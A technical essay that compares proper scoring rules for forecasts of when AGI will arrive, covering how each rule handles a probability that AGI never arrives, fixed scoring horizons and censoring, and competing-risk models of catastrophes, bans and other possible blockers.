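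With this measure, the usual proof that the log score is strictly proper still works. Suppose a forecaster's true belief has density p but the forecaster reports q. Since ln x is never greater than x − 1, the expected gain from reporting q is

E[ln(q/p)] ≤ E[q/p] − 1 ≤ 0

The last step holds because E[q/p] is the total probability that q gives to outcomes that are possible under p, which can't exceed one. The gain is zero only if q and p agree everywhere, including at infinity. So if people could observe never, the log score would give forecasters a reason to report the probability they actually put on it.

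Giving infinity a size of one is a convention. If the size were ten, the density there would be π/10 and every forecaster's score for never would fall by ln 10, so comparisons between forecasters would stay the same.

### What changes when years become days

The unit of time is equally arbitrary. de Punder and colleagues show that multiplying an outcome by b changes its log score by −ln b. Switching from years to days multiplies every date by about 365, so the score for any dated outcome falls by ln 365, or about 5.90, while the score for never doesn't change.

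| Outcome | A's score, in years | In days | In centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives after 25 years | −4.44 | −10.34 | +0.16 |
| AGI never arrives | −1.61 | −1.61 | −1.61 |

When time is measured in years or days, A seems to do better if AGI never arrives than if it arrives after 25 years. When time is measured in centuries, the order reverses. Neither comparison means anything, because the difference between the two scores depends on the unit of time.

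When several people forecast the same question, changing the time unit doesn't affect how their scores compare, because it shifts all of them equally if the event happens and leaves them unchanged if it never does. The same is true of averages over many questions if everyone answers all of them. But the unit can affect the comparison when forecasters answer different questions. Suppose one forecaster answers ten questions and eight of the events happen, while another answers ten different questions and only two happen. Changing from years to days lowers the first average by 4.72 and the second by 1.18, so the first forecaster loses 3.54 points relative to the second without either changing a forecast.

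Survival researchers have a similar problem when they test models on several datasets. Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022), in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*, found that the absolute size of the log score depends partly on how many cases are censored. They advise comparing model rankings within each dataset instead of raw scores across datasets.

### Bins and baselines

One remedy is to divide the calendar into bins and score the probability of the bin in which the event happens. Yanagisawa (2023), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*, scores an event between two bin edges as the logarithm of the increase in the cumulative curve from the earlier edge to the later one. Every outcome, including "not by 2100", then has a probability rather than a density, so no score can exceed zero.

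The width of the bins still affects the score. If AGI arrives after 25 years, A scores −4.46 with one-year bins but −2.13 with ten-year bins, because A gave 1.15% to that year and 11.9% to the decade around it. Narrower bins give more weight to exact timing, so organizers of forecasting contests should fix the bins in advance according to how much precision they want.

One bin edge should also fall exactly on the horizon. Otherwise the record ends partway through a bin, and Yanagisawa's formula requires the true probability that an event that has not yet happened will happen before that bin closes. Nobody knows that probability. If the record stopped at the start of 2100 but the bin ran to 2106, A would put it at 3.7%, while forecaster B, who agrees with A until 2100 but is certain that AGI will arrive by 3100, would put it at 0.6%.

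The other remedy is to subtract the score of a fixed baseline forecast. For example, a baseline could give a 50% chance of no AGI by 2100 and spread the other 50% evenly over the 74 years before that, for a density of 0.0068 per year. If AGI arrives after 25 years, A scores ln(0.0118/0.0068), or about 0.56, more than the baseline. This difference is the same in days or years because the unit cancels. If AGI has not arrived by 2100, A scores 0.73 less than the baseline. The baseline must give some probability to no event by the horizon, since otherwise its score would be minus infinity if no event occurred. Averages over different questions are still hard to compare if some baselines are easier to beat than others.

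### Scoring an event that has not happened

Unless something has made AGI permanently impossible, the record in 2100 will show either an arrival date or only that AGI has not arrived yet. The log score for a horizon H is therefore

event at time t, up to H: ln f(t)

no event by H: ln S(H)

where S(H) is the forecast's probability that the event has not happened by H. These are the logarithms of the two terms that a patient contributes to the likelihood in a medical study. Under this rule, A scores −4.44 if AGI arrives after 25 years and −1.42 if it has not arrived by 2100. B gets exactly the same score in both cases, and for any other arrival date before 2100 as well.

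Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, include this rule among several for forecasts with a fixed horizon. They note that cutting forecasts off at the horizon also works when a forecast gives some probability to the event never happening. They test the log score on simulated product failures and use other scores for real forecasts, such as those from an Australian flood model that covers only the next seven days. In more than 81% of the model's runs, the river did not reach even the minor flood level within that week.

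De Punder and colleagues show how to confine a scoring rule to the outcomes of interest. They merge all the other outcomes into one, add up their probabilities, and apply the original rule to the shortened list. For an AGI forecast scored in 2100, the list contains each date up to 2100 and the outcome "not by 2100", which has probability S(H).

Their example is a vase holding one silver ball, two orange and three blue. Jim wins a car if he draws the silver ball. He believes the vase holds one silver ball, four orange and one blue, while Pam believes it holds two silver, one orange and three blue. If they forecast all three colors, Pam's expected log score is about 0.20 better. But if they forecast only whether Jim wins, orange and blue become a single outcome. Jim's probability of one in six is then exactly right, so he gets the best possible expected score even though he is badly wrong about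 the orange and blue balls. Pam's probability of winning is one in three, and her expected score is 0.07 lower than his.

Anyone scoring the forecasts in 2100 can't distinguish arrival after 2100 from never. The rule is therefore strictly proper only for the curve up to the scoring date, H. A forecaster expects a worse score from misreporting that curve, including S(H), the probability of no arrival by H, but not from misreporting how S(H) divides between arrival after H and never.

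A different formula can't fix this, because no score based only on recorded data can be strictly proper for differences beyond the end of observation, as Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*.

### Unresolved questions need a score too

Scoring only the questions whose events have happened would reward people for hiding their never share. A could multiply the density at every date before 2100 by 1/0.7585, claim that AGI was certain by then, and gain 0.28 whenever it arrived. If AGI didn't arrive, the claim would go unscored, so A would lose nothing by making it.

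Taggart and colleagues demonstrated the problem by simulating 10,000 products, each of which failed after three successive random delays. The best-informed forecaster knew how long the first two delays would last and had the right distribution for the third. Another knew the same things but assumed that the third delay would be half as long on average. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. The researchers used a different rule, the continuous ranked probability score, to score only those products, and the forecaster who expected failures too early scored better. Under the log score above, applied to all the products after six months, the best-informed forecaster scored better, averaging −0.55 against −0.71.

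Scores for arrivals alone are incomplete because they leave out whether the event happens in time. The remedy in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) is to add a separate score for that. With the log score, the two parts add up to the rule already given:

ln f(t) = ln F(H) + ln[f(t)/F(H)]

If AGI arrives after 25 years, A's score of −4.44 is the sum of −0.28 for giving a 75.85% chance of arrival by 2100 and −4.17 for its timing forecast, given arrival by then (the parts add up to −4.44 before rounding).

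Leaving even some unresolved questions unscored distorts the incentive. Zobolas and colleagues prove that the censored log score can become improper if some cases never have the event and some are observed forever. A case that meets both conditions never gets a score, so a forecast that puts too little probability on never can get a better expected score than the true distribution. If organizers scored every question where the event happened by 2100 but left half of the others open and unscored, A would get the best expected score by reporting a 13.7% chance of no AGI by 2100 instead of the 24.15% A believes. A fixed horizon H prevents this as long as every question unresolved at H gets ln S(H).

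Why observation ends also matters. Jonkers and colleagues assume that, given what the forecaster already knows, when observation ends is unrelated to when the event happens. A horizon fixed in advance meets this condition. If a forecasting site closed because of a war, the assumption might fail, since the war could also stop AI research.

### What it costs to leave never out

Suppose forecaster D has A's arrival distribution but puts no probability on never. D's density is then 1.25 times A's at every date, so D scores ln 1.25, or 0.22, more than A if AGI arrives by 2100. If AGI has not arrived by then, D scores −2.96, which is 1.54 less than A, because only 5.2% of D's probability lies after 2100.

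D therefore expects to beat A only if

0.22 × P(AGI by 2100) > 1.54 × P(no AGI by 2100)

which means that the chance of no AGI by 2100 must be below about 13%. D puts that chance at 5.2%, and so should leave never out. For A, who puts it at 24.15%, copying D would lower the expected score by 0.20.

The gain from leaving out "never" is always 0.22 if the event happens by the horizon, but the possible loss grows the longer the organizers wait.

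| Horizon | D's loss if no AGI by then | D gains on average if P(no AGI by then) is below | A's P(no AGI by then) | D's average loss if A is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years (2031) | 0.04 | 84% | 85.5% | 0.005 |
| 25 years (2051) | 0.30 | 43% | 49.4% | 0.03 |
| 50 years (2076) | 0.82 | 21% | 30.8% | 0.10 |
| 74 years (2100) | 1.54 | 13% | 24.1% | 0.20 |
| 200 years (2226) | 6.39 | 3% | 20.0% | 1.10 |

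A 20% probability on never hardly affects the expected score over five years, so a contest with short horizons gives people little reason to think about that probability. Even with a horizon of 2100, if A's probabilities are right, A loses to D about 76% of the time, because D scores higher whenever AGI arrives by then. A has the higher expected score only because it wins by larger margins. Someone who believes A's forecast but cares more about ranking first on this one question than about the average score therefore has a better chance by leaving never out. Over 20 independent questions of the same kind, A would finish ahead of D about 89% of the time, again assuming A's probabilities are right.

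The loss can be far larger if a forecaster's tail is thin. Suppose someone expects AGI around 2036 and spreads their probability in a bell curve with a standard deviation of five years. If AGI has not arrived by 2100, their score is about −85. Moving just 1% of the probability to never would have raised that score to −4.6, and would have lowered their score by only 0.01 if AGI had arrived. Someone who gave no probability to arrival after 2100 or to never would score minus infinity. A forecast that gives zero density to some dates before the horizon also risks a score of minus infinity, as Zobolas and colleagues note of survival models.

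The protection comes from having enough probability beyond the horizon, whether on never or on later dates. B has no probability on never and scores the same as A. The slowly falling survival curve 20/(20 + t) has none either, but it leaves 21.3% after 2100 and would score −1.55 if AGI had not arrived by then, close to A's −1.42. A poor score in that case would show that a forecaster was too confident that AGI would arrive by 2100, but not that they should have put more probability on never.

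### Can a forecaster inflate or hide a never share?

As long as the curve up to 2100 stays the same, A can report any never share from zero to 24.15% without worsening the expected score. To appear certain that AGI is coming, A can publish B's forecast. To appear more pessimistic, A can move the 4.15% on later arrival to never. A's true belief gets the best possible expected score, but so do all these alternatives, which makes the log score proper but not strictly proper for the never share.

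A later horizon would penalize misreporting, but only slowly. If AGI had not arrived by 2200, B would lead A by only 0.08. If it had not arrived by 3000, only a tenth of B's probability after 2100 would remain, and B would be 2.1 points behind. By 3100, B would score minus infinity.

Exaggerating the never share lowers a forecaster's expected score if it changes the curve before 2100. Suppose A keeps the same arrival distribution but reports a never share of 40%. The reported chance of no AGI by 2100 rises from 24.15% to 43.1%. A would then score 0.58 more if AGI had not arrived by 2100 and 0.29 less if it had. By A's own beliefs, the expected score falls by 0.08. Reporting 22% instead of 20% lowers it by only about 0.001, so forecasters have little reason to care about a difference of two percentage points, even where the rule is strictly proper.

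### What a good score says about never

If AGI arrives, each forecaster's score depends only on the density they gave to the arrival date. This property is called locality, and according to *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020), the log score is essentially the only smooth, proper rule for continuous outcomes that has it. Someone who put 50% on never and spread the rest evenly over the next 42.5 years would have almost exactly A's density at 25 years. If AGI arrived then, both would score −4.44, although A put only 20% on never. A good score would show that a forecaster had put a lot of probability near the right date, but we could infer little from it about their never share.

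If AGI has not arrived by 2100, forecasters who gave that outcome a high probability will score best. A forecaster who put it at 95% would score −0.05, whether they thought AGI was impossible or expected it in 2101. A reader would have to look at the forecast and the reasons behind it to learn which of these the forecaster believed.

Scores from many questions could show whether a forecaster tends to overestimate or underestimate the chance that events happen by a given date. De Punder and colleagues prove that, if two forecasts each fully specify the curve up to the horizon, the most powerful statistical test between them uses the difference in their censored log scores. No other test with the same false-alarm rate is more likely to detect that the second forecast is right when it is. Given enough questions like this one, the test could separate A from D. But A and B get the same censored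 log score whatever happens before 2100, so the best possible test with a 5% false-alarm rate would favor B 5% of the time, whether A or B was right.

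## What do other scoring rules do with a date at infinity?

The log score depends only on the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. Other scoring rules also depend on how close the forecast came, so a forecaster who was sure of AGI in 2050 loses less if it arrives in 2052 than if it arrives in 2090. "Never" is a problem for these rules because it is infinitely far from every date.

### Why the ordinary CRPS is infinite

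The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the forecast's cumulative curve, F(t), with the outcome, drawn as a step that is zero before the event and one afterward. It squares the gap between them and adds up the squares over all dates, so lower is better. If the event happens at time T,

CRPS = ∫₀^T F(t)² dt + ∫_T^∞ (1 − F(t))² dt

Suppose the forecast gives a probability π, strictly between zero and one, that the event never happens. If the event happens, the step stays at one from then on, but F never rises above 1 − π. Each later year therefore adds at least π² to the second integral, so the loss is infinite. If the event never happens, the step stays at zero and the first integral has no upper limit. F approaches 1 − π, so each late year adds almost (1 − π)², and the loss is again infinite.

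For forecaster A, whose never share is 20%, these yearly additions are at least 0.04 if AGI arrives and nearly 0.64 if it doesn't, so the total loss is infinite either way. Reporting a never share of zero still gives an infinite loss if AGI never arrives, and reporting 100% gives one if it does. Because A believes both outcomes are possible, every report has an infinite expected loss, and A has no reason to prefer the honest one.

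### Stopping the clock, weighting dates and rescaling time

The simplest repair is to stop both integrals at the horizon H, as Jonkers and colleagues do when observation ends on a fixed date. If nothing has happened by 2100, A's loss is

0.64 × ∫₀^74 (1 − exp(−t/25))² dt = 0.64 × 39.06 = 25.0 years

If AGI arrives after 25 years, A loses 2.7 years for the period before arrival and 5.5 for the period from then until 2100, a total of 8.2. Forecaster D, who agrees with A about when AGI will arrive if it arrives but gives no probability to never, would lose 5.9 years in that case and 39.1 if AGI had not arrived by 2100. The expected loss under A's probabilities is 15.2 years for A and 16.8 for D.

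The truncated score also penalizes people who are certain and wrong less than the log score does. Someone who was sure AGI would arrive at the start of 2036 would lose 64 years if it had not come by 2100, whereas their log score would be minus infinity. But nothing after 2100 counts towards the truncated score, so Forecaster B, who agrees with A until 2100 but is certain AGI will come by 3100, always gets the same score as A.

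Another fix keeps all future dates but gives later ones less weight. *Weighted scoringRules* (2023) credits this version to Matheson and Winkler (1976) and to Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), who multiply the squared gap at each date by a weight w(t). If the weights over all future time add up to a finite total, no loss can exceed it. With weights that fall by 3% a year, the total is 33.3 discounted years. A then loses 3.4 if AGI arrives after 25 years and 8.9 if it never does.

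A forecaster could also rescale time, which is equivalent to weighting the CRPS. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel, 2022) shows that a weighted CRPS equals the ordinary CRPS after replacing each date t with v(t), the total weight up to t. With the 3% discount, v turns infinity into 33.3. Stopping at H means using a weight of one before H and zero after it, so v(t) is the smaller of t and H, and every later date, including infinity, counts as H. Rescaling doesn't work if infinity stays infinite, as it does when time is measured as ln(1 + t), which only brings distant dates closer together.

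The weights determine how much the tail matters. With a 3% discount, 11% of the weight falls after 2100, and A's expected loss would rise by only 0.001 discounted years if A published B's forecast. With a 0.1% discount, 93% of the weight falls after 2100, and the same misreport would raise A's expected loss by 18 discounted years. But if AGI had not arrived by 2100, organizers would have to keep watching for centuries to apply that penalty. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* recommends weighting when some outcomes matter more to the user than others, so a government planning for this century might reasonably give later dates no weight.

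Organizers must choose the weights before anyone forecasts, and the weights may depend on the date but not on what happens. Allen and colleagues give a formula for the best report when the whole score is multiplied by a weight that depends on the outcome. If arrivals by 2100 counted three times as much as non-arrivals, A's best report would be a 9.6% chance of no AGI by 2100, instead of the 24.15% A believes.

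Holzmann and Klar weight by outcome without this distortion by first reweighting the forecast in the same way, then scoring it. If only arrivals by 2100 count, their method scores a forecast's timing given arrival by 2100. A and D have the same timing given arrival, so they would always tie, even though D leaves out the possibility of no arrival.

### What a series of deadlines tests

The Brier score is the squared gap at a single deadline. For a deadline d, the loss is (1 − F(d))² if the event has happened by then and F(d)² if it has not. Someone who believes the probability is F but reports x expects to lose

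F(1 − x)² + (1 − F)x² = F(1 − F) + (x − F)²

The last term is the loss added by misreporting. It is zero only when x equals F, so the score is strictly proper for the probability at that deadline. The table gives A's losses at four deadlines, each at the start of the year, and how much A's expected loss would rise if A claimed a never share of 40% with the same arrival distribution.

| Deadline | A's probability of AGI by then | Loss if AGI has come | Loss if it has not | Cost of claiming 40% never |
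|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 26.4% | 0.542 | 0.070 | 0.004 |
| 2051 | 50.6% | 0.244 | 0.256 | 0.016 |
| 2076 | 69.2% | 0.095 | 0.478 | 0.030 |
| 2100 | 75.9% | 0.058 | 0.575 | 0.036 |

The CRPS is the Brier score added up over every possible deadline, so adding up the Brier scores for a series of deadlines roughly approximates the truncated CRPS. If AGI had not arrived by 2100, A's Brier scores for the start of each year from 2027 to 2100 would add up to 25.3, close to the truncated CRPS of 25.0.

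A series is attractive in practice mainly because it gives results long before 2100. Each deadline tests one point on the cumulative curve, and the early points show a lot about how soon a forecaster expects AGI but little about the never share. Before rounding, the penalty for doubling the never share is about eight times as large at the 2100 deadline as at the 2036 one. Adding more deadlines doesn't create more independent tests, because a single arrival date settles all of them. Seventy-four yearly questions about AGI are much weaker evidence about a forecaster than one question about each of 74 unrelated technologies.

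The series tests nothing after its last deadline. Moving that deadline from 2100 to 2200 would barely help to separate A from B, because A puts the chance of no AGI by 2200 at 20.1% and B puts it at 21.7%.

### Quantiles that have no date

Many surveys ask for quantiles, such as the year by which AGI is 50% or 90% likely. The usual score for a forecast q of the quantile at level α, often called the pinball loss, is

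event later than q: α(T − q)

event at q or earlier: (1 − α)(q − T)

For a 90% quantile, each year the event comes after the forecast date adds nine times as much loss as each year it comes before. A's probability of arrival never reaches 80%, so A's 90% quantile is infinite, and reporting it would give an infinite loss if AGI arrived. Even A's median, 24.5 years, would give an infinite loss if AGI never arrived.

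Allen and colleagues give a general form of the score that allows a repair. The true quantile is still a best report if T is replaced with v(T) and q with v(q), where v is an increasing function. Jonkers and colleagues' version for a fixed horizon caps both dates at H, so an answer of "no date by 2100" counts as 74 years. If A gives that answer for the 90% quantile, A loses 4.9 years when AGI arrives 25 years from now and nothing when it hasn't arrived by 2100.

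Suppose the survey form requires a year before 2100, and A gives 2083, the 90% quantile assuming AGI does arrive. A would then lose 3.3 years if AGI arrived after 25 years and 14.8 if it had not arrived by 2100. The invented date raises the expected loss by 2.6 years under A's own probabilities. A would not need to invent a date if the form accepted "no date by 2100".

The cap also removes the distinction between late and never. A's 78% quantile is in 2118 and A has no 90% quantile, but both count as 2100, as does B's 90% quantile, which is in 2685. Asking about many levels would show where the answers change from a year to "no date by 2100". That level is 75.85% for both forecasters, which gives the probability of AGI by 2100 but not the probability that it never arrives.

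### Scores in use that reward false forecasts

Researchers usually compare survival models on many patients followed for different lengths of time. Some of the scores they use are not proper. Avati, Duan and colleagues (2018) proposed one, the Survival-CRPS, in *Countdown Regression*. They predicted deaths from hospital records, including a set of over 3 million patients, about 2.6% of whom had a recorded date of death. They argued that the log score penalizes confident errors so heavily that models trained on it make predictions that are too spread out.

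If a patient dies during observation, the Survival-CRPS is the ordinary CRPS, with the second integral running to infinity. If observation ends first, at time c, the score is only the integral of F² up to c. Avati and colleagues claimed that this was a weighted CRPS and therefore proper. Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, showed that it is neither a weighted CRPS nor proper. In one of their examples, the true distribution had a loss of 3.884 and a false one 1.646. The log score ranked the two correctly.

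In a contest that ends in 2100 and is scored with the Survival-CRPS, the part of the curve after 2100 counts only if AGI has arrived by then, and in that case any probability that it still hasn't arrived adds to the loss. The best report is therefore the honest curve up to 2100, followed by a jump to certainty that AGI has arrived. This removes both A's never share and B's later dates. By B's own beliefs, the honest forecast has an expected loss of 30.0 years, and the one with the jump has 15.2. A's honest forecast has an infinite expected loss.

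Avati and colleagues found that models trained on their score gave more concentrated predictions while remaining calibrated, meaning that predicted probabilities matched observed frequencies. Some of that concentration may come from the flaw. Their calibration check left out each patient after that patient's records stopped, the period in which the score rewards false certainty. Stopping both integrals at c, as in the truncated CRPS, removes the flaw.

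The concordance index measures how often a model gives higher risk to the patient who has the event earlier. *Position* (Lillelund, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that over 80% of survival studies use it as their main measure. Because the index considers only the order of the patients, a model could greatly overstate everyone's chance of never having the event and still get a perfect score. The index also can't score a forecast of a single event like AGI, because it needs at least two cases to compare.

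### The dispute over corrections

The Brier score can't be calculated directly for patients who drop out before the deadline, because their outcome is unknown. The standard correction leaves them out and gives the remaining patients more weight. If half of the patients drop out at random before the deadline, each one still under observation at that point counts double. Researchers disagree about whether this correction is sound.

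Rindt and colleagues find the corrected score proper if dropping out is unrelated to patients' characteristics and the weights are right. Otherwise a false forecast can score better than the true one. In one of their examples, the false forecast had a loss of 0.204 and the true one 0.220. They attribute this to the difficulty of estimating the weights, not to the Brier score itself. Zobolas and colleagues reply that the problem is more fundamental and remains even when the weights are known exactly, if some cases never have the event and some are never lost to observation.

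Suppose a large set of questions all have A's survival curve, so 49.4% of the events have not happened after 25 years. Observers are still following 75% of the questions at that point and will follow 50% forever. Zobolas and colleagues' formula then makes 42% the best report for the 25-year deadline.

But this result, like theirs for the log score, leaves out cases that observers follow forever without the event happening. At the 25-year deadline, anyone following such a case can see that the event has not happened, and the scoring formula gives it an ordinary loss. Including these cases brings the best report back to 49.4%, so the objection applies only if organizers leave those cases unscored. Lillelund and colleagues still list the Brier score averaged over time as proper when dropout is random.

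Yanagisawa corrects scores another way, using weights based on the probability that an unfinished case will have the event within a given period. His scores are proper if those probabilities are correct, but in practice researchers often take them from the forecast they are scoring. Jonkers and colleagues tested this practice in four simulated settings. With weights from the forecasts, a binned version of the CRPS ranked the true forecast first in one setting, second in two and last of five in the fourth. With the correct weights, it ranked the true forecast first every time. They instead base the weights on how observation ends, estimate them separately and use the same weights for every forecaster. Their method also ranked the true forecast first in all four settings, though it still relies on a good estimate of how observation ends.

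An AGI contest can avoid the dispute by fixing its horizon in advance and scoring every forecast at that date, because no case then drops out early. The table compares four scores for such a contest, with A's results if AGI arrives after 25 years and if it has not arrived by 2100. Higher is better for the log score, and lower for the other three.

| Score | A's result: arrival after 25 years / none by 2100 | Finite? | Proper? | Sensitive to the never share? |
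|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | −4.44 / −1.42 | Yes, unless the forecast ruled out what happened | Strictly, for the curve up to H | Only through the curve up to H |
| CRPS truncated at H | 8.2 / 25.0 years | Always | Strictly, for the curve up to H | Only through the curve up to H |
| Brier score at 2100 | 0.058 / 0.575 | Always | Strictly, for the probability at that deadline | Only through that probability |
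| 90% quantile score, capped at H | 4.9 / 0 years | Always | Yes, but all quantiles after H count as H | Only through the capped quantile |

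## What could stop AGI from ever being built?

Organizers can't calculate any score by 2100 that directly tests a forecaster's probability that AGI will never be built, so the forecaster has to defend that probability by explaining what would prevent AGI. Either AGI is impossible, or something permanently stops people from building it. An obstacle that permanently stops them is called a competing risk, or a blocker for short.

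### A race between AGI and a blocker

Let h₁(t) be the rate at which AGI arrives at time t and h₂(t) the rate at which a blocker does, in both cases given that neither has happened before. Statisticians call these cause-specific hazards. The probability that neither event has happened by time t is

Q(t) = exp(−Λ₁(t) − Λ₂(t))

where Λ₁ and Λ₂ are the two hazards summed from zero to t. AGI can arrive at time u only if neither event came earlier, so the probability that it has arrived by time t is

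I₁(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h₁(u)·Q(u) du

This is the cumulative incidence of AGI. Replacing h₁ with h₂ gives the blocker's cumulative incidence, I₂(t), and I₁, I₂ and Q always add up to one. If one of the two events must eventually happen, Q falls to zero and the never share is the probability that the blocker comes first.

Suppose AGI has a constant hazard of 4% a year and a blocker has one of 0.5%. The chance that the blocker comes first, and AGI is therefore never built, is 0.5/4.5, or 11.1%. By 2100 there is an 85.7% chance that AGI has arrived, a 10.7% chance that a blocker has, and a 3.6% chance that neither has. If AGI's hazard were 2% a year and the blocker's were unchanged, the chance that AGI is never built would rise to 20%, because the blocker would have longer to arrive first.

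A race like this can produce the same curve as a mixture cure model. Forecaster A gives a 20% chance that AGI never arrives and otherwise expects it after 25 years on average. Hazards of 3.2% a year for AGI and 0.8% a year for a blocker give exactly that curve. But if the 20% is the chance that AGI is impossible, it should rise to 40% after 25 years without AGI. In the race, a forecaster who sees neither AGI nor a blocker in those 25 years should leave it at 20%, because both hazards are the same as before.

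### Why a blocked case is not a censored one

Sanyal warns that treating a blocked case as censored, as if observation had merely stopped, can overestimate how often the event happens, because it removes cases that can no longer have the event.

Suppose 100 hospital patients are at risk of an infection. In the first week 30 get it, and at the end of that week 20 others recover and are no longer at risk. Of the remaining 50, 30 get the infection in the second week. In total, 60% have been infected. The standard survival estimate multiplies the fractions that escape infection each week, 0.70 × 0.40, which gives 28% uninfected and 72% infected. The extra 12 points come from assuming that the 20 who recovered would have caught the infection in the second week at the same rate as the 50 still at risk.

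In the AGI race, the same mistake gives a 94.8% chance of AGI by 2100, from 1 − exp(−0.04 × 74), instead of 85.7%. Over all future time, it gives 100% instead of 88.9%, which leaves no chance that AGI is never built.

Cure models with competing risks avoid this error, but they define "cured" in different ways. In 18 of the 26 papers that Sanyal reviews, a cured case is immune to every event in the model. In the other eight, it is immune to only one event and can still have others. A forecast of AGI needs the second definition, since a world that can't build AGI can still suffer a catastrophe. In the race above, the probability that neither event ever happens is zero, but the probability that AGI is never built is 11.1%.

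Sanyal also sorts the models by how they combine timing with the type of event. Mixture models first assign each case an event type, then a date that depends on that type. The "vertical" model reverses this order. It models whether anything will happen, then when, then which event it was. That suits AGI better, since nothing suggests that the outcome is already fixed. Other models are based on the number of hidden causes, or give each event its own defective distribution.

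If the times to AGI and to an event that would block it are independent and both have defective distributions, the chance that neither event ever happens is the product of the levels at which their survival curves flatten. If AGI's curve flattens at 30% and the blocker's at 60%, that chance is 18%. The chance that AGI is never built is higher than 18%, because AGI is also never built if the blocker comes first.

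### Catastrophes

The clearest thing that could stop AGI from ever being built is human extinction from a cause other than AGI, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that a catastrophe will kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period by 2100. If AI progresses rapidly by 2030, the median estimate is 15% for a catastrophe from any cause and 10% for one caused by AI.

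Most of that risk can't add to the probability that AGI is never built. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, so AGI has essentially arrived and later disasters can't prevent it. The slow scenario is more relevant. In that scenario, the median expert gives AI-caused catastrophe a 2% chance by 2100 and attributes about 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI. Dividing 2% by 30% suggests a total catastrophic risk of about 7%, although medians from different questions may not be consistent with each other.

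A 7% chance over 74 years of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is a hazard of about 0.09% a year. If every such catastrophe ended AI research forever, and the hazard for AGI were 4% a year, there would be a 2.3% chance that one would prevent AGI from ever being built. But more than seven billion people would survive, and some of them could resume the work. If one catastrophe in ten ended the research permanently, that chance would be about 0.2%.

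### Bans

In the same survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. That is far short of a permanent ban, since delaying the release of one already-built model by a few months would count. Forecasters who expected restrictions to come later argued that governments usually regulate how companies deploy AI, not what they do before release. In June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two existing Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

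Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favored slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI systems. But slowing and stopping have very different effects on the probability that AGI is never built, and what researchers want is not a forecast of what governments will do.

Even ambitious proposals often aim to delay advanced AI rather than prevent it. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. The plan is a recommendation, not a prediction, and superintelligence still arrives under it.

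A delay can still make it more likely that AGI is never built, because blockers have more time to arrive. The table starts from the same yearly chances as before, 4% for AGI and 0.5% for other blockers, and assumes that a pause or ban changes only the chance for AGI.

| Policy | Never share |
|---|---|
| No pause or ban | 11% |
| Ten-year pause | 15% |
| Worldwide ban with a 1% chance of collapse each year | 41% |
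| Worldwide ban that never ends | 100% |

A two-week pause across the whole field would add less than 0.02 percentage points to the probability that AGI is never built. A pause might lower that probability if it made an AI-caused catastrophe before AGI less likely.

The ban in the third row lasts 100 years on average but is certain to collapse eventually if nothing else happens first. A ban can last forever only if its hazard of collapse falls fast enough that the total over all future years is finite. If the hazard began at 1% a year and halved every 50 years, the ban would have about a 49% chance of never collapsing. Someone who gives a permanent ban a high probability therefore has to explain why it would become harder to overturn over time in every country able to build AGI. None of these surveys and proposals gives a probability that this would happen.

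### Economic and physical limits

Shortages of chips, money, researchers or energy could also hold AI back. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), these limits slow growth but don't end progress. Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, moved the 90th percentile of his timelines from 2062 to 2085 to allow for unknown flaws in the model and possible shortages of data. The remaining 10% covers both later dates and never, and he doesn't divide it between them.

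METR, which measures AI capabilities, published *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* in February 2026. The note concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress "hits a wall or is deliberately slowed." Hitting a wall would mean that growth in computing power and staff slows around 2030, nobody finds a better design, and companies run out of new ways to turn spending into better performance.

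Such a wall could last for decades without being permanent. Researchers could keep looking for better designs, and AGI could remain unbuilt forever only if their yearly chance of success shrank fast enough that the chances, added up over all future years, had a finite sum. Doubting current methods is also different from expecting AGI never to arrive. For example, the forum post *Frozen skills aren't general intelligence* argues that simply enlarging today's systems won't solve problems such as learning from video, but it still expects solutions eventually, "barring catastrophe."

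Cost could be a more lasting obstacle under some definitions of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute counts a system as AGI only if it is commercially available and costs at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labor. A system that matched professionals at every kind of non-physical work but always cost ten times as much as they do would never count as AGI by this definition, though it would under one without a price limit.

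### Loss of interest

People might also give up on AGI, though there is little sign of this now. Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes human-level AGI as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organizations. Interest could still collapse if progress stalled, or if cheaper, narrower systems did everything customers would pay for.

A loss of interest is even less likely to be permanent than a ban. Nobody would have to overturn a law to resume the work, and any government or company with enough money could try again as long as the knowledge survived.

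In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panelists which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its summary of the survey doesn't list their answers. Because the question stops at 2040, any answer would be limited evidence about what could stop AGI from ever being built. An electricity shortage, for example, might well block AGI until 2040 but end in 2045.

### Arguments that AGI is impossible

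Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) that AGI is impossible, so nothing has to block it. They reason that AGI would have to emulate how people behave in dialogue, but no mathematical model can capture that behavior, so no program can emulate it.

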